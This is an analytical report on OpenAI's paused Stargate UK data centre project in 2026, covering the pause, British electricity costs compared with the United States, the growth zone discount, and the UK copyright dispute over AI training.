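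The Next Web based its headline on a Guardian report from a day earlier that OpenAI apparently did not visit a key Stargate UK site before the project's announcement in September 2025. The site is almost certainly Cobalt Park, the only one OpenAI had named. The headline's "never visited" goes further than the Guardian's finding, which covers only the period before the announcement. The Next Web does not explain whether the Guardian relied on documents or on people who spoke to it, and the OpenAI statement it quotes is about the April pause. The lack of a planning application is better established, because anyone can check the council's public register.

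If nobody from OpenAI visited the site, that would be understandable. A company that plans to rent chips can reasonably leave the inspection to its supplier, and OpenAI had promised only to explore renting them. Its staff did tour possible sites in the United States, but OpenAI was then considering building on them. The lack of a visit would fit with other signs that the project was at a very early stage when the partners announced it. It would be harder to excuse Nscale for not visiting, because Nscale was to install the machines.

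Ministers seem to have been in a hurry. They announced the zone on the day Donald Trump landed, while the technology department was still working through the rest of the 200 or so proposals. Kendall had just taken over the department from Peter Kyle, who had signed the July memorandum with OpenAI. Place North East, a property news site, reported plenty about Blyth but found the details of the Cobalt Park project "scant". But the competition for growth zones had been open since February, so the zone itself was not improvised for the state visit. If anything was rushed, it was more likely the zone's link to OpenAI. That is an inference from the dates, and it does not show that anyone skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

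The government has disclosed little about the project since the pause. In a written answer of 21 April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told an MP that energy pricing and regulation in Britain had not changed since the zone's announcement, implying that OpenAI was objecting to conditions it had already accepted. He added that Cobalt Park was already in discussions with alternatives. Asked in a follow-up question whether Nscale would still invest in the zone, Narayan replied six days later, under the same heading on Parallel Parliament, that discussions with individual companies were "commercially sensitive". This suggests that Nscale's plans were at best undecided, since a minister who knew the company was staying would have had good reason to announce it.

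### The two sites since the pause

The taskforce met for the second time on 12 May 2026, nearly eight months after its launch. The UK government used the occasion to announce AI training for 30,000 primary school children and support for 1,000 teachers. Its press release does not mention OpenAI, Nscale or Stargate UK.

Cambois is the more advanced of the two sites. In the May prospectus, the combined authority still expected QTS to open there in 2028. Cobalt Park has the same working data centres as before the announcement, and the authority described the expansion only as "plans". Dods Political Intelligence cites an analysis of planning data from August 2026 that found patchy activity across other growth zones too, but noted that the programme was at an early stage.

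In early December 2026, the North East Combined Authority still promised over 5,000 new jobs on its *AI Growth Zone* page, and the prospectus was still out for consultation. The page no longer gave an investment figure, and it named no company to replace Nscale and OpenAI at Cobalt Park.

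## The pause of April 2026 and the project's status since

OpenAI had given only one date for Stargate UK, the first quarter of 2026, and that quarter ended with no chips in place. According to the business news site Verdict, OpenAI had explored leasing up to 8,000 GPUs from Nscale, as it had promised in September, but did not go ahead. By April, Nscale had also delayed a separate project, its Essex data centre, from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027.

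### How the news came out

Politico reported on 8 April that OpenAI had put the project on hold, according to Knobloch's *High energy costs and regulations* on the German technology site Heise. OpenAI emailed a statement to reporters the next day, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) is time-stamped 10:37 UTC that day. The trade publication Capacity credited Bloomberg with the first report in *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation* (2026), but Bloomberg's own reporter, Bergen, credited Politico in *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK data centre citing energy costs*.

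The date usually given for the pause, 9 April, is therefore the day the news spread. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed when it made the decision, which could have been at any time in the first quarter. There may also have been no single decision, and a lease may just have gone unsigned. Capacity also wrote that delays to Stargate UK and other large OpenAI projects had emerged earlier that week, but it named no source and may have meant Politico's article.

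Journalists offered another explanation from the first day. Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before a stock market listing. The news site Semafor grouped the pause with OpenAI's decisions to close its video app and not to expand its main data centre in Texas. OpenAI mentioned neither its spending nor a listing in its statement.

### What OpenAI's statement committed it to

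The fullest version of OpenAI's statement, in The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs*, is four sentences long. In it, OpenAI praises Britain's prospects in AI, calls London its largest international research hub, gives its position on Stargate UK and lists what it will do in the meantime.

OpenAI's sentence on Stargate UK begins "AI compute is foundational to that goal", referring to the government's ambition to be a leader in AI. OpenAI was presenting the project more as something Britain needed than as something OpenAI needed, which is useful for a company that wants concessions. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, suggested in Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* that the pause might be a way to press ministers for clearer support. The wording is consistent with his suggestion but doesn't prove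 it, since most companies describe their plans as good for the host country.

OpenAI then wrote that "we continue to explore Stargate UK". The previous September it had said it would "explore offtake", so, taken literally, it was still doing what it had said it would do, but it no longer gave a number of chips, a quarter or a site. None of the four sentences contains the word "pause", and someone who read only them might not have realised that anything had stopped. Bloomberg and others reported that OpenAI said it was pausing, and the company may well have used the word with them.

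In the rest of the sentence, OpenAI says it "will move forward" once "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" make long-term investment in infrastructure possible. "Will move forward" is firmer than anything OpenAI wrote in September. But "such as" means that regulation and energy costs are only examples. If Britain fixed both, OpenAI could still name another obstacle, for instance the supply of chips, without contradicting itself.

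OpenAI also gave no electricity price at which it would sign, no law it wanted passed or repealed, and no date by which it would reconsider. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* noted the lack of specifics on regulation and speculated that the problem was copyright. By Knobloch's account, OpenAI had told Politico that its investment decisions depended on several factors, including predictable rules on matters such as copyright. A strict copyright law could be as predictable as a permissive one, and OpenAI did not explain which it would accept.

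The phrase "long-term infrastructure investment" is slightly odd from a company that would only have paid rent. OpenAI probably meant a lease of several years, which would commit it to British electricity costs throughout.

OpenAI's stated conditions are too vague for outsiders to check whether Britain has met them, or how far it still has to go. This vagueness does not show that the reasons were insincere, since companies rarely publish the terms they would accept, and OpenAI may have told ministers privately what it wanted.

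### A pause, a cancellation or an unused option

OpenAI paused the project before it had leased any chips or Nscale had started building at Cobalt Park. The park had about 35 MW of data centre capacity at the time, according to Computer Weekly. The first phase, of 8,000 GPUs, would have needed 17 MW by a rough estimate, about half of that capacity, in data centres that already had other customers. The full 31,000 GPUs would have needed about 67 MW, nearly twice the park's capacity. Most discussion of expanding the park seemed to concern the OpenAI and Nscale plans, so the pause probably stalled the expansion as well.

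Most news organisations called it a pause, and The Next Web (2026) added that it was "not a cancellation". There is some support for this, since OpenAI said it was still exploring the project and the technology department said it was continuing to work with OpenAI and other companies on computing capacity. But the word "pause" suggests that work was under way and could resume from the same point. If OpenAI changed its mind, it would have to begin with the contract. Nscale would then have to raise the money, buy the chips and find somewhere to put them, and would almost certainly need planning permission for the larger version.

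"Cancellation" is even less accurate, because OpenAI does not appear to have had an order or contract to cancel.

The arrangement most closely resembled an option that OpenAI never took up. The holder of an option may buy something but doesn't have to, and loses at most the fee it paid if it doesn't buy. In September 2025, OpenAI could rent up to 8,000 GPUs or none, and when the quarter ended it had rented none. The arrangement was probably weaker than an option, because an option obliges the seller to keep the goods available at an agreed price. Neither company announced a price, and Nscale had no British chips to reserve.

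Nscale's campus at Narvik in Norway, which Nscale and OpenAI had marketed as part of Stargate, is a good comparison because Nscale had capacity to rent out there. On 15 April, six days after the British news, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft would rent 30,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips from Nscale at the site. OpenAI had been in talks about the capacity but did not reach an agreement, and British regulation and energy prices cannot explain that outcome. Once Microsoft signed, the capacity was no longer available to OpenAI. Another customer was unlikely to take Stargate UK's capacity in the same way because nobody had built any, which is partly why OpenAI could keep describing the project as still possible.

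### The £31 billion headlines

The £31 billion in TechRadar's headline is the total for the state-visit package, to which OpenAI had pledged no money, so it had no such sum to halt or withdraw. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Stargate Pause Puts 5,000 UK Jobs, AI Growth Plans at Risk* was more accurate, describing Stargate UK as one part of a £31 billion agreement between the two countries. A more realistic estimate of what Britain may have lost, perhaps only temporarily, is about £730 million for the first phase and £2.8 billion for the full project.

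The 5,000 jobs in eWeek's headline are likewise the forecast for the whole growth zone. Most of them would probably come from the Cambois data centre, which went ahead. The National made a smaller error of the same kind when it wrote that OpenAI "had agreed to deploy" its project in the zone. OpenAI had only declined to sign a deal, but mistakes like these made the pause look like the collapse of a signed one.

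### What OpenAI kept going in Britain

Verdict, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI and Nscale were still in commercial discussions in April. Verdict did not specify what the discussions were about, and the two companies had also been negotiating over Narvik, so the report is weak evidence that talks on the British project were continuing. Nscale declined to comment when Bergen asked about the pause, and Nvidia did not immediately respond. The government would not discuss Nscale's plans, and neither OpenAI nor Nscale seems to have commented publicly on the state of the talks since.

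OpenAI was much more definite about its London office. On 13 April, four days after the statement, it announced it had secured its first permanent premises in the city, at Regent Quarter near King's Cross. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* gives a capacity of 544 people, against a London staff of about 200 at the time. The London staff work in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales. OpenAI had about 100 staff in Britain when it signed its memorandum with the government in July 2025.

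The office makes it hard to argue that OpenAI was pulling out of Britain. It is poor evidence against the energy explanation, though, because an office uses very little electricity compared with a data centre, and researchers in London can run their experiments on computers in Texas. The announcement does show how much detail OpenAI publishes once it has made a decision. OpenAI named the buildings, the number of desks and the opening year, but had never been that specific about Stargate UK.

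OpenAI told Bergen that it would also keep working with the government on providing ChatGPT and other services for public use. In its statement it described this as "delivering on the commitments under our MOU" (the memorandum of July 2025), but it no longer mentioned the memorandum's section on infrastructure. In September it had named critical public services as a use for its British capacity, but by April it was offering the services without that capacity. It did not explain in the statement where the models would run.

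### From late April to December 2026

In its next large infrastructure announcement, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had reached its 10 GW goal in the United States. By then, Stargate had become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data centre plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Stargate UK likewise seems to have been a name for a set of intentions, with no company of its own. If OpenAI lost interest, it would have nothing to wind up and might never need to announce the project's end.

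At London Tech Week in June, the government promoted investment pledges from two other companies, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company Nebius. On 4 July, in an article prompted by the Guardian's report about the site visit, The Next Web still described Stargate UK as paused. The article quoted OpenAI's position from April, so the company had apparently said nothing newer since.

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of a separate data centre deal with Nscale (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, 2026). Of the 58,640 GPUs that Nscale had advertised for Britain in September 2025, about 54,000 were for Microsoft or OpenAI. OpenAI had still not signed a deal by October 2026. Nscale's 14 MW project with BT was going ahead in July, but 14 MW is less than the first phase of Stargate UK would have needed.

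As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor its partners appear to have announced a restart or a formal end to the project, which is best described as dormant. OpenAI's April statement is still its latest known position. The government has scheduled one change that directly affects the conditions in that statement, a cut in energy costs for data centres in AI growth zones, which Verdict reports will start in 2027. OpenAI has not indicated whether the cut would be large enough for the project to resume, so next year may be the first real test of how much the energy condition mattered.

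## Electricity prices, the first reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI never said what electricity price it would accept, but official British statistics allow a fair estimate of its extra cost. On assumptions that favour OpenAI's explanation, running the first 8,000 GPUs in Britain would have cost about £25 million a year more than in the United States, adding about a sixth to the total cost of computing. That is a real disadvantage, but most of it already existed when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025.

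### What makes up a large user's bill

Businesses pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy a small electric heater uses in an hour. Energy traders use megawatt-hours (MWh), which are a thousand times larger, so 1p per kWh equals £10 per MWh.

The largest part of the bill is normally the wholesale price, which suppliers pay to generators. The market uses the cheapest generators first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last generator needed sets the price for all of them. In Britain that is often a gas-fired power station, so the price that wind farms and nuclear plants receive also depends on the cost of gas. Most countries price power this way, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) points out, but they differ in how often gas sets the price and how much gas costs.

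Network charges pay for building and maintaining the lines that carry the power. Bills also include policy levies, and an LSE briefing lists seven on household electricity from April 2026. Some, such as the Renewables Obligation, subsidise wind and solar farms. Another, the Capacity Mechanism, pays power stations to be available when demand is high, and a newer one helps to finance nuclear plants. Businesses pay most of the same levies, plus the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use that the government introduced to encourage efficiency.

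Official statistics do not break down an AI data centre's electricity bill, but market prices allow a rough estimate of the wholesale share. In June 2026, electricity traded at £98 per MWh for the coming winter and £77.50 for the following summer, according to TEAM Energy's *UK Wholesale Energy Prices* (2026). The average of the two, about £88, is 40% of the £219 that very large British users were paying early in the year. The dates do not quite match, but roughly £130 per MWh must have gone on networks, levies, taxes and the supplier's own costs. That is about twice what the average American industrial customer pays in total, so a British data centre would pay more than an American one even if wholesale power were free.

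People in Britain disagree strongly about which part of the bill is to blame. Evans (2026), in *Revealed*, reported an analysis that attributes nearly 90% of the rise in household electricity bills since 2020 to wholesale costs driven by expensive gas. The Prosperity Institute's *Good money after bad* argues that the main cause is the cumulative cost of policies to speed up renewables, and reports that electricity subsidies rose from £0.5 billion in 2010/11 to £11.8 billion in 2024/25. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and much of the growth in subsidies came before 2020.

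OpenAI was choosing between countries, so the more relevant question for Stargate UK is why electricity costs more in Britain than elsewhere. Gas explains only part of the difference. In the second half of 2025, British businesses paid slightly less for gas than the median across Britain and 14 EU countries, but the most for electricity, according to *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2026), published by the British energy department (DESNZ). Gas plants can still make British electricity expensive if they set the wholesale price more often than they do on the continent. In May 2026, British wholesale electricity prices were over 30% above the EU median, according to PwC's *Powered up or priced out* (2026). A difference of that size is about 2p per kWh. But in the first half of 2025, large British users paid 14p per kWh more than the median for the same 14 EU countries, so most of the difference probably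 comes from network charges, levies and taxes.

ECIU's *International energy prices* quotes the trade body UK Steel, which concluded instead that wholesale costs are now the main reason its members pay more than their European competitors. But the government already exempts steelmakers from most levies and refunds much of their network charges, so the wholesale price makes up most of what they still pay. Data centres do not get this relief, so UK Steel's finding should not be applied to them.

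### The official prices and the "four times" claim

The average British business paid 24.14p per kWh in the first quarter of 2026, including the Climate Change Levy. The price falls as consumption rises. Catalyst Commercial's *Business Energy Cost Index* (2026), which sorts the official figures by customer size, gives 35.02p for the smallest businesses, 25.00p for medium ones, 23.93p for large ones and 21.93p for very large ones.

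The 21.93p price is the best available guide to what Stargate UK would have paid, though it may be somewhat too high. Catalyst Commercial leaves out the energy department's "extra large" category, which may be the right one for a data centre of this size. A customer that signs for many years, or buys directly from a wind farm, might also negotiate a below-average price.

Industrial electricity is expensive in Britain on any of these figures. Britain had the highest price in 2024 among the 25 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly rich countries, that reported one, according to the department's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2025). The median was 15.79p. *Cost of doing business*, by the employers' group CBI, puts British prices nearly two-thirds above the median, which implies about 26p. The gap with western Europe is even wider for large users. Turver calculates from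 official data in *High UK Electricity Prices Continue into 2025* that they paid 25.33p in Britain in the first half of 2025, against an EU-14 median of 11.25p.

After the pause, British electricity prices were most often compared with those in the United States and the Nordic countries. On the day the news spread, The Next Web wrote that British industrial prices were among the highest of any IEA member and "more than four times" those in the United States, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The IEA table for 2024 cannot be the source for all of that, because Finland is the only one of the four with a complete entry. The United States and Norway supplied no industrial price, and Sweden supplied no tax data.

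The claim was roughly right for the United States in 2024, when the average American industrial customer paid a little over 8 cents (6.4p) per kWh, about a quarter of the British 26p. But by early 2026 very large British users were paying 21.93p, about three and a half times the 2024 American price.

The Nordic figure is harder to check. Finland was the cheapest of the 14 EU countries for medium-sized business users in the second half of 2025, followed by Sweden. For large users, Britain's price would be four times Finland's only if Finland's were about 6p, a little over half the EU-14 median. That is plausible, but the published figures do not show that Britain was "more than four times" as expensive as all four countries. The difference matters little to OpenAI's case, because a ratio of three and a half would also be a serious handicap.

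### How the Iran war moved prices

The Middle East conflict began to push up energy prices in March 2026, about a month before the pause. It led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main shipping route for oil and liquefied gas. By May, crude oil cost 68% more than in February. Electricity prices in Britain follow gas prices, and electricity costs have risen for businesses of all sizes since 2025-26, mainly because of the conflict, according to Cornwall Insight's *Business Energy Price Tool*.

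The official prices for the first quarter barely show this. The average business price rose by only 0.6% from the previous quarter and was 6.2% lower than a year earlier. Many businesses have fixed-price contracts that they renew at different times, as DESNZ notes, so a jump in the wholesale price reaches them late and unevenly. When OpenAI paused, the average British business was still paying less than a year before. OpenAI would not have got that average price, because new customers pay a price based on the market when they sign.

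Power for next-day delivery was expensive in the third week of June, but its price fell from £108.86 to £97.71 per MWh over the week. The lower price for summer 2027 partly reflects weaker demand in warm weather, but it also suggests that traders did not expect a lasting crisis. A company considering a lease of several years would have cared more about these later prices than about the spring peak.

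Even a large wholesale increase has a limited effect on a project of this size. Each extra £10 per MWh would add about £1.5 million a year to the electricity bill for the first 8,000 GPUs. If the war had raised the price by £30 per MWh for the whole lease, the extra cost would have been less than £5 million a year, a fifth of the difference in electricity costs that already existed between Britain and the United States. The war probably widened that difference, because American power stations burn mostly American gas.

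Prices remained above normal later in the year. In October the cap on household energy bills, which covers gas and electricity together, reached £1,723, its highest level in three years. It will rise by another 26% in January 2027, taking British household bills to 70% above the EU average, according to Euronews' *UK households' energy bills to rise to 70% above EU average* (2026). These figures are for homes and are a poor guide to what a data centre would pay, but high household bills make it harder for ministers to give data centres cheaper power. OpenAI did not mention the war in its April statement, and it could not have known then how long the effects would last.

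### The extra cost of running Stargate UK in Britain

Nscale's plans for Loughton imply 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, the first phase of Stargate UK would need about 17 MW and the full version about 67 MW. Running at full load for a year (8,760 hours), the first phase would use about 152 gigawatt-hours (GWh, each a thousand MWh) and the full version about 589 GWh.

This example uses the 21.93p paid by very large users as the British price. For the American price, it uses a quarter of that, about 5.5p, which assumes the "four times" claim is correct. That is lower than the American average, so the example overstates the gap in favour of OpenAI's explanation.

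Nvidia's investment figures for Britain imply a cost of about £92,000 per GPU, which probably includes some of the building and cooling. To compare this with the cost of electricity, the example spreads it evenly over five years and leaves out interest.

| | First phase (8,000 GPUs) | Full version (31,000 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 17 MW | 67 MW |
| Electricity used in a year | 152 GWh | 589 GWh |
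| Yearly bill at the British price | £33 million | £129 million |
| Yearly bill at the American price | £8 million | £32 million |
| Difference | £25 million | £97 million |
| Yearly cost of the chips | £147 million | £568 million |
| Chips and electricity in Britain | £180 million | £698 million |
| Chips and electricity in the United States | £155 million | £601 million |
| Extra cost of Britain | 16% | 16% |

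OpenAI would have paid four times as much for electricity in Britain as in America, but only about 16% more for computing overall, because the chips make up most of the cost and their price is the same in both countries. Running one GPU for an hour would cost about 48p in electricity in Britain and 12p in America, plus about £2.09 for the chip itself.

The Next Web called the price difference "structural" for a 100 MW data centre and argued that it compounds as capacity grows. The annual sum does grow, to about £144 million at 100 MW on the same assumptions. But the cost of the chips grows at the same rate, so the extra cost of locating in Britain stays at 16% whatever the size of the project.

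The 16% depends on uncertain assumptions, most importantly how long the chips remain useful. If OpenAI or Nscale expected to replace them after three years, their yearly cost would be much higher and Britain would be only about 10% more expensive. Interest on borrowed money would also reduce the percentage. But Epoch AI's figure for a Stargate site in Texas, about $38 million per megawatt, implies a lower capital cost than Nvidia's figures. Using Epoch AI's figure and a five-year chip life, Britain would be about 24% more expensive.

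The estimate of electricity use could be too high, because chips rarely run at full load all year. At 80% load, the difference for the first phase would fall from £25 million to £20 million. The estimate could also be too low, because Nscale described Loughton as having 50 MW "of AI capacity", which may not include all the power for cooling. A reasonable range for the extra cost of being in Britain is between a tenth and a quarter.

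### Whether the price difference changed OpenAI's decision

Electricity prices can explain the pause only if power costs more in Britain than elsewhere, the difference is large compared with the project's total cost, and it changed OpenAI's decision.

*Does the UK have the 'most expensive' electricity in the world?* (Full Fact, 2025) confirms that in 2024 Britain had the highest industrial electricity price of all the IEA members with data, both with and without taxes. OpenAI meant its British capacity for work "where jurisdiction matters". Customers who need the computers to be in Britain cannot use a cheaper data centre in Texas, so they might accept a higher price. But OpenAI had not announced any such customers. Without them, it would have been paying extra to do work in Britain that it could do elsewhere.

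For a company that buys computing by the gigawatt and can choose between countries, an extra 16% is a good reason to prefer another site. Nscale might have had to give up much of its profit to match an American offer. But OpenAI could easily have afforded the extra £25 million a year. The Next Web reported that OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in late March 2026, and the extra cost is less than 0.03% of that. If OpenAI had wanted the project for political reasons, it might reasonably have paid that much for the British government's goodwill.

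The hardest claim to support is that the price changed OpenAI's decision, because Britain's high electricity prices were already public when the project was announced in September 2025. The government had published comparisons with other countries for years, and Nscale, which had chosen to build most of its early capacity in Norway, certainly knew what British power cost. Policy had also become slightly more favourable since the announcement, because in November ministers had promised cheaper electricity for growth zones. It is not obvious why OpenAI would pause the project in April over prices it had apparently accepted in September.

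One possible defence of OpenAI is that it had never accepted the price. It had promised only to explore renting, which includes finding out what the supplier would charge. It could have known that British electricity was expensive without knowing how much of the cost Nscale would pass on, or for how many years Nscale would guarantee the price. This defence is reasonable but limited, because anybody could have done the calculation above in September, and OpenAI chose to announce the project first.

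The war is a better explanation, since it began after the project was announced. In April the technology minister said that British energy pricing had not changed. This was roughly true of the official averages, but new contracts had become more expensive and their prices much harder to predict. OpenAI's statement referred to conditions for "long-term infrastructure investment", and a company worried about long-term costs might well wait for a war to end. However, the sums involved were small, and OpenAI asked for better conditions in Britain rather than saying that it was waiting for the market to settle.

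It is also possible that the price stayed the same but OpenAI became less willing to pay it. By spring 2026 OpenAI was cutting back on several projects, and a company trying to save money will reconsider costs it used to accept. If so, OpenAI's stated reason is sincere but incomplete, because the company was making cuts for the sake of its own finances and the price of electricity made Britain an easy place to make them.

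OpenAI's decisions elsewhere support this version. It also failed to sign for capacity at Narvik in Norway, where, according to The Next Web, electricity costs less than a quarter of the British price, and it chose not to expand its main data centre in Texas. Cheap power was therefore not enough to make OpenAI sign. Expensive power may still have mattered in Britain, since a company can reject different sites for different reasons, but these decisions make it unlikely that OpenAI would have gone ahead with Stargate UK in April if electricity had cost the same in Britain as in Norway.

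In *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’*, the trade publication Data Centre Review questioned whether the project would ever have become a reality, and noted that OpenAI had been vague about its scale from the start. If OpenAI never intended to rent the chips, the price of electricity could not have changed its mind. The public evidence does not settle what OpenAI intended, but it is consistent with OpenAI being mildly interested in Britain and needing a good offer to go further. In that case, a cost 16% above the alternative could have been enough for it not to go ahead.

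### The growth zone discount

Five months before the pause, the government promised electricity discounts to data centres in some growth zones. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a policy paper from the technology department (DSIT), set the discounts at up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England. Cobalt Park is in the North East zone, so Stargate UK could have qualified for up to £14 per MWh, or 1.4p per kWh. The discount will start in April 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary legislation in time, and the government will review it in 2030.

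The regional differences come from a bottleneck in the grid. On windy days Scotland can generate more electricity than the lines can carry south. The grid operator then has to pay wind farms to switch off and other power stations closer to the customers, usually gas-fired, to switch on. Customers across the country pay these constraint costs through their bills. A data centre in Scotland or northern England can use some of the power that would otherwise be wasted, which reduces the payments. The government plans to give the data centre a discount in line with the saving by exempting it from part of its electricity system charges.

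To qualify, a data centre must be part of a growth zone project in an area where extra demand relieves the grid. The government left the details to a consultation. It gave the maximum rates for a 500 MW data centre, about seven times the size of the full Stargate UK. It did not say in the paper whether a smaller one would receive the same amount per MWh. It also left unclear whether a company that rents space in an existing building, as OpenAI and Nscale might have done at Cobalt Park, would count as part of a growth zone project.

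DSIT also advertised a saving of up to £80 million a year for a 500 MW data centre. This figure seems to be based on the Scottish rate and a data centre running at about three-quarters of its capacity. At the North East rate, the same data centre would save about £47 million a year.

The government says other customers will pay nothing extra for the discount. That may be true, but they could miss out on a saving. If a new data centre reduces constraint costs, everyone's bills could fall a little, but under this scheme the data centre gets the benefit instead. The saving is also uncertain because data centres run day and night, including on calm days when Scotland has no surplus wind power. If the discounts exceeded the savings, somebody would have to cover the difference. *Brits to foot power bill for datacenters under UK AI plans*, an article reposted by Briefly, pointed out that taxpayers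 would be subsidising data centres if the government paid.

The discount would have been small for Stargate UK. At the full £14, it would save about £2.1 million a year for the first phase and about £8.3 million for the full version. The British price would fall from 21.93p to 20.53p, still more than three times the American average. The difference between the two countries would fall from £25 million to £23 million for the first phase, and from £97 million to £89 million for the full version. Overall, Britain would be about 15% more expensive instead of 16%.

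The discount was also poorly timed. If OpenAI had taken the first chips in early 2026, it would have paid the full electricity price for at least a year. The discount would then have applied for about three years before the 2030 review, when the government could reduce or end it. A lender or tenant signing a longer contract could not have relied on the discount throughout.

The rates do not appear to have changed since. GOV.UK now labels the policy paper as a publication of the former Starmer government, which is routine after a change of prime minister and does not withdraw the policy. On 28 October 2026 the finance ministry published *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), whose first section is titled "Lower electricity bills". The others cover investing in local communities, meeting high environmental standards, creating jobs and strengthening national security. Most of these sound like things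 the government expects from data centre companies, so the first may well be about reducing other people's bills. In early December the Scottish Greens urged ministers, in *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres* (2026), to reconsider the discount while household bills were rising, which suggests the discount was still government policy.

Britain offers much more generous relief to some other industries. The UK government's *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme* is a new programme to cut electricity costs for manufacturers that use a lot of power relative to their size. Data centres would not normally qualify because they don't manufacture anything. With relief of this kind, British steelmakers expect to pay £91 per MWh in 2026/27, according to EUROMETAL's *UK steel industry faces higher power costs than European rivals* (2026). They complain that French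 competitors will pay £61 and German ones £79, but £91 is less than half the average price very large British users paid in early 2026.

At the steelmakers' price, the first phase of Stargate UK would have had an electricity bill of about £14 million a year instead of £33 million, and Britain would have been only about 4% more expensive than the United States. The government could therefore remove most of the disadvantage if it made other customers or taxpayers pay for it. The steelmakers' price is £128 per MWh below the average for very large users. The largest discount ministers have promised data centres, £24 per MWh in Scotland, is less than a fifth of that.

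## Regulation, the second reason, and the copyright dispute

OpenAI gave "regulation" as a condition for Stargate UK without saying which rules it meant. Copyright is the most likely candidate, because a year earlier OpenAI had asked Britain to let AI companies train models on other people's work without permission. But OpenAI planned to use Stargate UK to run finished models, and copyright law restricts that far less than it restricts training.

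### Which rules OpenAI meant

OpenAI's remark to Politico about predictable rules is its only known comment on the pause that points to a particular area of law, copyright. In Knobloch's account of the remark, such rules are one factor among several, while Verdict reported that they were "central". OpenAI does not say in either account that copyright law stopped the project.

The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had cited an unfavourable regulatory environment "around AI copyright", and Computer Weekly wrote that it had cited the government's stance on AI training in particular. OpenAI's emailed statement does not mention copyright, so both articles may rest on the remark to Politico. Amanda Brock, who runs the open-source software body OpenUK, said in Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* that it remained to be seen whether copyright was the real reason or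 "a convenient excuse".

The technology news site DIGIT instead linked the pause to uncertainty about Britain's "still-forming AI regulatory framework". Britain has no general AI law. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes told Computer Weekly that the country needed one to give companies clarity, but that he did not expect a bill in the King's Speech, the government's legislative programme, in May 2026. DIGIT's explanation is weak because Britain had no AI law in September 2025 either, and there is no public sign that OpenAI asked for a bill or objected to one. Still, a company might well hesitate to sign a long lease without knowing what a future law would require.

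Planning rules are an even less likely reason, because no council had received a planning application for Stargate UK. The wait for a grid connection is a bigger problem for British data centres in general, though few people would call it regulation.

### What British law says about training

Copyright lets the author of a work, or whoever has bought the rights, decide who may copy it. It protects the way a journalist words an article, for instance, but not the facts in it. AI developers have to copy works before training models on them, even if, as they argue, the models learn only unprotected patterns and facts.

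The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how AI models are trained. A developer downloads billions of texts or images, converts them into a form the model can process, and uses them to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, storing a work by any means counts as copying. A developer who downloads a protected work in Britain therefore infringes copyright at the first step, unless it has a licence or an exception applies. Converting the work may create further copies.

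Some developers have cited two exceptions in the Act. One allows certain temporary copies, and the other allows computer analysis for non-commercial research. Both have conditions, and neither gives a company like OpenAI a general right to train a commercial model.

The Act does not stop a company from training abroad, because copying is normally governed by the law of the country where it happens. Large AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. They rely there on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission if a court considers it fair. That defence is not secure, since more than 70 AI copyright cases have reportedly started in American courts. The EU allows commercial data mining unless the rights holder has opted out.

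### The opt-out proposal and why it failed

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing copyright law. It considered leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in every case, or allowing data mining for any purpose, but it preferred a compromise similar to the EU's. This exception would let AI companies copy any work they could lawfully access unless the rights holder had opted out in a form that software can read.

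OpenAI wanted the exception without the opt-out. In *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025), it complained that the EU had no clear technical standard for opt-outs, so neither side knew which ones were valid. It also said that each new training run would need another legal check for works whose owners had opted out since the last one.

OpenAI already linked copyright to data centres in that response, writing that investment in AI infrastructure was "only possible" in countries whose laws clearly support technological research and development. So it did not invent the complaint in April 2026 to excuse the pause. But "only possible" was an exaggeration, because OpenAI announced Stargate UK five months later even though Britain had not changed the law.

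Creative industries also opposed the exception, for almost the opposite reasons. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected in principle, saying that consent must be "obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance objected on practical grounds, saying that opting out would be a heavy burden for individual creators and impossible for large volumes of work. Copies of a photograph or song can also appear on websites that its creator does not control.

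Rights holders also argued that nobody would pay for a licence if the same material was available free, and that they would then have to compete with models trained on their own work. A licensing market already existed for some of them. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were in active talks, while independent record labels reported very few approaches from smaller developers.

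Only 3% of the 11,520 responses supported the opt-out, and 10% wanted no change. An earlier count, which excluded emailed responses, found 88% in favour of requiring licences, according to Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. These percentages are a poor guide to public opinion, since people chose whether to respond and many used template letters. The opt-out was also unpopular with AI companies. Several told the government that if opting out were easy, so many rights holders would do it that the exception would be nearly useless.

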